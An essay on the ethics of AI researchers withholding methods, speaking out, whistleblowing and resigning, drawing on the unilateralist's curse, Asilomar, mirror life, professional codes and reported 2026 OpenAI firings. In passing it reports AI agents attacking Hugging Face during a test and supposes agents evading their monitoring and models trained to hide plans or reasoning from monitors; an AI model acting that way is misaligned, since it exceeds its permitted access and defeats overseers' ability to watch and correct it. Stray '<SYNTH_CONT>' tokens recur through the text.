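A worried researcher often has choices between telling everyone and telling no one. If she finds a trick that makes most chatbots explain how to build a weapon, she can tell the developers privately, give them three months to fix the problem, and then publish. Computer-security researchers often do this with software flaws. The same approach achieves little if she has found a cheaper way to train models, because developers have nothing to fix. She should probably keep the method to herself unless safety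 researchers have a real need for it. She could announce that cheaper training is possible without explaining how, but rivals would still learn that the search is worth paying for.

Withholding a paper can keep a student from getting a job. A supervisor who asks for this should at least be willing to describe the unpublished work in a letter of recommendation, as far as is safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

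Suppose ten researchers have independently discovered the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With twenty researchers, it rises to 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Nobody has to be selfish or unusually careless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and a large group usually includes someone far too optimistic. In the late 1970s, for example, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how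 a hydrogen bomb works and published it to protest nuclear secrecy, although every government thought to know the secret had kept it.

Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a researcher who is about to be the first to publish should wonder whether others have already had the same idea and kept quiet.

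The 65% figure depends on the researchers making their mistakes independently. If all ten trust the same flawed argument, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release will be closer to 10%. If their mistakes are independent, one researcher's decision to withhold the method may not be enough, because there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish it. But there is a 39% chance that none of them will, in which case her decision keeps it secret.

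Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone. The researchers can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't talk, each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one of the paper's models, when four people could act, each should do so only if the benefit she estimates is larger than the typical size of their errors. Or each can keep her own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". If the ten researchers vote and follow the majority, they will release the method only if at least six of them are wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

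*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that people who know about the curse can allow for it, so it doesn't affect every possible decision-maker. That's a fair correction, but a researcher can't count on all nine of the others knowing about it.

Deferring to the group can go badly wrong if the group has the wrong members. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to build a dangerous system leaves out those who thought it too dangerous and never learned how. In AI, a poll of a company's capabilities researchers would miss everyone who had quit or refused to join, and many of the voters would own shares in the company. The people who would bear the risk wouldn't have a vote either. Deferring to national law lets the most optimistic country go ahead and make the decision for all the others.

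A group can also be too cautious. If publishing a safety method would do good, but any one of ten people can block it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that somebody will block it. A researcher who wants to avoid the unilateralist's curse should therefore favor a majority vote over giving everyone a veto.

The hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favor conformity, since dissidents have often been right. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. Ellsberg also told the public something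 it needed in order to judge its government. Publishing a cheaper way to train dangerous models doesn't usually do that, so a researcher considering it has more reason to defer to colleagues than Ellsberg did.

### Norbert Wiener refuses to share his work

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company who was working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947.

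In his letter *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener accepted that scholars normally give information to anyone who seriously wants it. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he no longer thought sharing it was always innocent. He expected guided missiles to kill foreign civilians and protect nobody at home, and he didn't want to take part. But he also disliked military secrecy, and thought continuing it in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He wanted scientists to have a say in what they withheld.

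Wiener knew that the missile researcher could get the paper from the government, so he called his refusal a "pro forma" protest, but he was glad to raise the issue publicly. Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener canceled a talk on calculating machines that same month because the military had paid for the conference. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honorable but of limited use.

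Fenwick was right about the old paper, which people could still request from a government archive. Wiener's promise not to publish future work that might help "irresponsible militarists" could have had more effect, because nobody can request an idea that its inventor never wrote down. Similarly, an AI researcher who has doubts about a method has far more control over it before she puts it in a shared company document than afterwards.

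### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create new diseases. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, the letter covered two kinds: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that copies itself, and combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

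Many scientists protested the moratorium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale had argued at an earlier meeting that researchers should accept some risk, because safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium anyway. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under strict guidelines.

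Berg says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the 1974 pause without any documented harm to public health. The people who had seen no danger turned out to be right. The pause still wasn't a mistake, because nobody had that evidence in 1974 and it delayed the most worrying experiments only briefly.

Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists at Asilomar because they had raised the alarm about their own work and had made sacrifices by stopping it. They also acted before anyone had organized a lasting opposition, let reporters watch them argue, and wanted to write workable rules before politicians wrote stricter ones. He doubts that a similar meeting would succeed where money or deep moral disagreements divide the participants. Critics complained that Asilomar's narrow agenda left out biological warfare,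 and Berg replies that the participants had to concentrate on the most immediate dangers.

### Biologists give up mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not be effective against it, so if it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants.

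Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working toward making a mirror cell when biosecurity experts invited her and other scientists to discuss the risk. They tried for weeks to prove that the danger wasn't real, but couldn't. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for an end to research that could lead to such an organism, and Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on it, as The New York Times (2024) reported. Several of the scientists had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

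So far the restraint seems to be holding. Ireland writes in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they won't pay for it, although the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to people trying to build mirror cells as recently as 2019. But major scientific bodies haven't declared a moratorium, and researchers disagree about mirror ribosomes, the protein-making machinery of a mirror cell. Mirror ribosomes could help drugmakers without going into a living cell, but they would also bring mirror life closer.

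Some biosecurity experts want to test whether immune systems would recognize mirror bacteria, using experiments that don't help anyone make the bacteria. This is a good example of differential technological development, because the results would improve estimates of the danger without increasing the danger itself.

An informal agreement not to create mirror life may not last. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarizes a report by the research organization RAND, cautions that some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a way to prepare for stronger government action.

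### Does AI have what made restraint possible?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers give up | Some experiments for less than a year | A goal at least ten years away | Products that already earn billions |
| Benefits they can keep | Nearly all, after a delay | Drugs made from mirror molecules | Existing models and narrower systems |
| Where to draw the line | Two named kinds of experiment | Living mirror cells, with ribosomes disputed | No agreed line |
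| Who could ignore the line | A few specialist laboratories | Few laboratories now, perhaps more later | Several rich companies, backed by competing countries |

AI has one of the advantages that Berg describes, since many of the people warning about the danger are doing the work themselves. But Berg and Adamala stopped their own work when they gave their warnings, while most worried AI researchers have continued theirs. Outsiders may reasonably find a warning less convincing when the person giving it is still working on the next model.

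Money is a bigger obstacle. A biologist who waited for the Asilomar meeting in 1974 lost some time, but an AI company that stops could lose its customers to a rival. Funders also have less influence over AI than over mirror life, because the largest AI developers pay for their own research. And it's hard to separate the benefits from the danger, as chemists can with mirror molecules, because the same training that makes a model better at medicine can make it better at deceiving people.

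Individual AI projects can resemble mirror life much more closely than the field as a whole does. Suppose five academic groups know how to train a model to hide its plans from the people monitoring it, and no company yet makes money from the method. The groups could agree not to improve the method and to share what they know only with the people who build the monitoring tools. They would have to act early, because once a company relies on the method for a product, the groups would face the same commercial pressure as everyone else.

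## When should a researcher speak out, and what protects those who do?

Although a researcher who keeps quiet about a cheaper way to train dangerous models protects the public, silence about a danger may leave people exposed to it. Many professions, including computing, have codes of ethics to help with such conflicts, but people can train for technical careers without hearing much about ethics. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) recalls ending a 2015 Cambridge lecture with nine minutes on whose hands his students might be putting powerful tools into. Some of them wrote to say that they had never before heard a member of the mathematics faculty seriously discuss ethics.

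### The ACM and IEEE codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its current code in 2018. Under "Avoid harm", it asks members to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm." If their leaders don't act, members may need to "blow the whistle". The ACM also asks them to assess the situation carefully first, because misguided reports can themselves do harm. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it.

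These duties are hard to enforce. ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but AI companies don't require their staff to belong to either. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her license and her livelihood, whereas nobody needs a license to train a model. The lack of licensing also deprives researchers of some protection. An engineer under pressure to approve a bad design can tell her boss that signing would end her career and that the next licensed engineer would have to refuse too, while an AI researcher can only say that she disagrees.

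The codes also fit some dangers better than others. If an engineer finds a cracked bolt in a bridge, her company can replace it, and everyone still wants the bridge to stand. But when a company's stated goal is to build AI far more capable than people, the worst danger may come from achieving that goal. A researcher worried about that danger has no defect to report, and her managers already know what they are trying to build.

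One passage of the ACM code comes closer to her problem, requiring that a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted be reassessed frequently, "or it should not be deployed." That would be a demanding rule for frontier AI if companies took it seriously, but it applies to systems in use, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The code also requires that intended harm be ethically justified, but it treats unintended harm separately. A company that takes a 10% risk of catastrophe foresees the harm without intending it, so a researcher still has to decide for herself whether the risk is permissible.

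The codes are most useful on honesty. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) compares AI with medicine and law. He argues that people who buy AI systems usually can't judge the assumptions behind them, so those who have the information must be open about it. Dent was writing about software that advises judges and hiring managers, but the argument is stronger for systems that might endanger people who never bought them.

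### De George on when whistleblowing is a duty

Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, against the organization's wishes. The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for it in the early 1980s, in work on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought employees may blow the whistle if they meet the first three of these conditions, and must do so only if they meet all five:

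1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the danger.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried everything else within the company, including the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes.

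A researcher might have no secret memo, only an honest belief that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Strictly, she fails the first condition, because she doesn't think the harm *will* happen. But a large enough risk should count, just as an engineer should be allowed to warn passengers about an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The researcher can meet the next two conditions by telling her manager and then the board, although at some companies both may reply that they agree with her.

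She clearly fails the fourth condition, because impartial observers have seen most of the same evidence and their estimates of the risk range from below 1% to above 25%. She probably fails the fifth too, since one more worried researcher is unlikely to change what a company does. De George would therefore allow her to speak but not require it, which means he requires less of someone who thinks her work may kill everyone than of a Pinto engineer with a crash report.

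The last two conditions exist partly because whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes their careers, and it seems too much to demand this of someone who can't prove her case or expect to succeed. That reason is weaker when speaking out carries little risk. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, both posted their fears while working at Anthropic. Someone who could do the same at little risk can't justify her silence by citing what happens to people who leak documents.

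### Davis on complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis rejected De George's approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the night before it exploded in 1986. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened. By then he couldn't prevent the harm, but many people think he was right to testify, and perhaps obliged to.

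Davis argues that the obligation to speak out comes from the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. On his theory, the obligation falls on an employee who learned what she knows through her work for an organization she joined voluntarily. She must believe that the organization, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong, and that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The obligation holds even if she doesn't expect speaking out to succeed.

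Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity, which suits many AI researchers better because they can be complicit without proof that a catastrophe is coming. But his duty covers only what they learned at work, and their catastrophe estimates come mostly from published arguments. Researchers may learn other things at work, such as how worried their colleagues are or whether their company has a plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was informative because it drew on this kind of knowledge, and he didn't have to publish a document to make it.

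Davis's theory has a different problem with a researcher who speaks out but keeps her job. A pretraining researcher who announces her 10% estimate and then returns to work contributes as much to the next model as before. If the project is wrong, telling the public may satisfy one duty but barely reduce her complicity. If her company is doing nothing wrong, because it really does make a catastrophe less likely, she has no duty to speak under Davis's theory. She still shouldn't mislead people about the danger, but that follows from ordinary honesty.

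### Being honest about one's own estimate

People often use "speaking out" for three acts that carry very different risks: stating one's beliefs publicly, objecting inside the company, and disclosing confidential information. Public statements of belief need the least justification, because a researcher's opinion about the future of humanity doesn't belong to her employer.

The minimum duty is not to mislead. If a relative, a job applicant or a legislator asks a researcher whether her work is safe, and she believes it has a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, she shouldn't repeat the company's standard reassurance. Volunteering the estimate is a weaker duty, but it becomes stronger as more people rely on her. A safety lead who appears at product launches and says nothing about extinction lets the audience assume that she isn't worried, while an accountant's silence at the same company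 doesn't give that impression.

If she says only "10%", listeners don't know what outcome she means or by when. It would be more useful to say, "I think there's roughly a 10% chance of human extinction from AI by 2050. I could easily be wrong by a factor of three, I own shares in my employer, and I'm speaking for myself." This takes fifteen seconds to say and lets listeners compare her estimate with other people's.

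Some worried employees stay quiet because they think they have more influence that way. Managers may stop inviting a person known for alarming posts to the meetings where they decide on releases. Preserving influence can be a good reason to stay quiet, but it's also a very comfortable one, so someone who relies on it should be able to name a decision she has changed or has a realistic chance of changing. She can also avoid misleading people while she stays quiet by declining to reassure them.

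A researcher can reveal confidential information just by giving an opinion. Suppose she is testing an unreleased model and publicly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% in March and 40% in April. Rivals may guess that the model can do something new, and investors may guess that the company will delay it. She shouldn't pretend that she still believes 10%. She could decline to give a number for a few weeks while she reports her findings internally, and then explain why her estimate changed without describing the model.

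### Objecting inside the company

Managers can do more with a specific objection, such as "We aren't monitoring agents in this test," than with a general fear, such as "AI could kill everyone." An employee should put the objection in writing, send it to the person who can act on it and ask for an answer by a certain date. A colleague may then be able to show her that the warning is mistaken before it harms anyone, and if it's correct, there will be a record that the person responsible was told.

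A good internal objection can still fail. According to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter says the executives defended the quick pace of testing by pointing to their release deadlines (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

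De George thinks an employee in that position should work her way up to the board. This is sensible for most products, since selling a faulty car for a few more weeks will probably cause few deaths, while a false accusation can ruin a company. It's much less sensible if the next test could cause irreversible harm. In that case, she should skip any steps she can't finish in time and go to whoever can stop the test.

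### When to disclose confidential information

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A description of a training method may help careless developers catch up, and a list of security flaws may help thieves steal a model. But the public has a strong claim to know about dangers imposed on it without its consent, and companies can also use confidentiality to hide their own carelessness.

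An insider can often warn of a danger without revealing the technical details behind it. In a hypothetical case, she could tell the public that a company's agents evaded its monitoring in a third of tests without explaining how they did it. She can also choose who hears the details. A regulator or an independent auditor can check a technical claim without publishing it, while a journalist may not be able to check it and can't withdraw the details once they are published.

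It is harder to warn the public without helping rivals when the danger lies in the design itself. On September 1, 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Current models usually write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers read it to catch misbehavior, so the public has an interest in knowing about a change that hides it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If the report was accurate, it may have alerted the public to a danger and also shown rivals which technique to try.

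Auditors don't fully solve this problem either. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff nearly the same access as employees, but Anthropic's employees aren't supposed to tell them about categories such as "model architectures", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic says such information has a high risk of leaking. That concern is reasonable, but a model's architecture can determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, so the exception may cover one of the things auditors most need to know.

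Leaking to the press can be justified when the danger is serious and specific, safer channels have failed or are too slow, and the leak contains only what people need in order to understand the danger. A general estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't meet that standard, but a researcher can state it without leaking anything. The unilateralist's curse applies to leaks too, so she should first ask whether colleagues saw the same evidence and kept it private for a good reason.

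### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he quit after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AI that could rival people. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

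The agreements would have been objectionable even if nobody had signed one. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, but a non-disparagement agreement can stop a person from giving an honest opinion based on public facts. It also misleads the public, because if satisfied former employees can speak and worried ones can't, outsiders will think that former employees are more satisfied than they are.

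In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements about risk, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

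The last request went furthest, and a company could reasonably worry about who decides that the other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that trade secrets should be protected, and said that people should have to use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A company can therefore limit public leaks by building a channel that its staff trust.

The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's past agreements, as Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The complaint relied on this investor-protection rule because there was no law designed to protect people from dangerous AI.

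### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

Balesni had spent part of the summer trying to keep models' reasoning readable. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning, and Balesni shared a link to the draft in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about the OpenAI proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

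After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

The three researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI said it fired them. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked the company to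 remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. Its public statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the breach went beyond what the researchers described and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the firings,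 and that it had no problem with Wang's email access as such. It hasn't said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, as Korbak says, but they leave a company unable to check what its staff told an outsider. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or private employment records, but it could still show it to an independent arbiter whom both sides accept.

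Even if the firings were justified, the way OpenAI handled them could silence others. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell how to follow it, so the safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. In a letter published on October 8, the three said that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors, which would help honest employees whichever account is true. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations.

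On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer.

To protect herself, a researcher who works with auditors should get written permission that names the outsiders and the subjects she may discuss with them, use only channels her employer has approved, and keep to those subjects even when she likes and trusts the auditor. If her employer refuses to put the permission in writing, she knows before she talks to the auditors that she may not be protected.

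### Legal protection in December 2026

Whistleblower laws let someone who has been fired for speaking out seek compensation or her job back, but they don't usually stop the company from firing her. To be protected, she must belong to a group the law covers and have reported a kind of concern it covers to someone it allows her to tell. Three sets of rules matter most to AI researchers, and one of them is still a bill.

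| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
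| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in the same kind of role who can investigate or fix the problem | Their employer or a public authority | Their employer, federal authorities or Congress |
| Protection for telling the public | None | In limited cases | None |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to punish covered employees for protected reports or to use contracts to prevent such reports. The biggest companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

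The act covers far fewer people than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A safety evaluator probably qualifies, but a pretraining researcher who discovers the same danger may not. The act also covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that slowly handed control of its decisions to AI might cause humans to lose control permanently without any one incident that large.

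Korbak and Balesni might well count as covered employees if they worked in California. But METR isn't a government authority or a superior, so SB 53 wouldn't protect anything they told METR. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning its executives about a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them even without those warnings.

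The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can report a company that doesn't. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe her report is true. If her employer then penalizes her, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. The directive also protects her if she goes public after the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. That makes it broader than SB 53, but it still covers only reports about breaches of the law. It's also unclear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

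The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to get the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the defense bill at the end of that month. If the act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

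The new law's main advantage is that an employee wouldn't have to identify a law that was broken. Sayidali and colleagues imagine someone at OpenAI who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body about it. They say it's unclear whether existing federal law would protect her, because the statute that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. New York already gives private employees similar protection. Whistleblowers who won under the new law could get their jobs back, along with back pay and damages.

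Winning a retaliation case could still be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and an employee with a real grievance may face years of litigation before a court decides. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would let a court step in once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. It would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

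None of these laws clearly protects a researcher who says on a podcast that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She hasn't reported a breach or a specific danger, and she hasn't gone to an authority. The First Amendment protects her speech from the American government, not from a private employer. A California law stops employers from controlling their workers' political activities. It may help someone who campaigns for AI regulation, but it may not cover every remark about extinction. Her best protection may be a public promise from her employer that staff can state their own views about risk, which she can ask for before she accepts the job.

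A researcher who has evidence of a particular danger should see a lawyer before she copies any documents. Federal law lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The lawyer may also find protection in laws that aren't about AI. For example, Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares to the public, so their employees can now use the laws that protect people who report fraud against shareholders. If a company tells investors that it monitors its most dangerous models and an employee knows that it doesn't, that could be securities fraud, whether or not anyone believes that AI could cause a catastrophe.

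## When should a researcher resign?

A researcher who has warned her managers without success can keep arguing or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how people choose between complaining, which he called "voice", and leaving, which he called "exit", when an organization goes wrong. A resignation shows managers that something is wrong, though not always what, and it removes a person who might have pressed them to fix it.

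Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, leaving the railways with the customers least likely to complain. Resignations can weaken a safety team in the same way. Suppose six members of a ten-person team want to recommend delaying a release. If three of those six resign in protest before the vote, the team votes four to three against recommending a delay.

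A researcher who resigns can at least say why. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says the other companies nearly always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have done this. Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, so this is weak evidence, but the advice is easy to follow.

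Hirschman thought complaints work best when managers know that the person complaining might leave. Suppose a safety test would cost a company $20 million, and losing the researcher who demands it would cost $50 million. Her managers have a financial reason to agree if they think she is more than 40% likely to leave over a refusal. If losing her would cost only $1 million, the threat won't get her the test even if everyone believes it.

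Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign if Google sold its AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on its use. Dean was more valuable to Google than Turner was, and had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google signed the deal and Dean stayed. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits. That doesn't follow, since Google's leaders could have decided that the contract was worth the risk of losing him. Turner argues more convincingly that when people make a public pledge and then stay silent as their employer appears to break it, managers learn that they can ignore the next pledge.

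Hirschman also described how employees can become trapped in an organization that harms the public. A shipper who stops using a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but an employee who leaves such an organization is still exposed to the harm. She may feel that she has to stay to prevent something worse, and this feeling gets stronger as the organization gets worse. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War without resigning. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. An AI researcher who takes each new sign of recklessness as proof that her company needs her will stay however reckless it becomes.

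### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat helped build the atomic bomb because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate, according to a passage from his memoir quoted by Miller (2005). He never meant the Allies to drop it. He joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944.

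His reason soon began to look weak. In *Rotblat Account*, a museum's extract from the memoir, Rotblat writes that he had a "disagreeable shock" that March, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that his presence wasn't really justified. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. Late in 1944, he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, and he resigned.

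American officials nearly stopped Joseph Rotblat from leaving the Manhattan Project, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of another interview. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a history blog, says that security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying, that his belongings disappeared on the train journey, and that he wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

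Rotblat said almost nothing to his colleagues about his objections when he left, so his reasons couldn't persuade them. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he didn't publish a full explanation of why he had left until *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), four decades after his departure.

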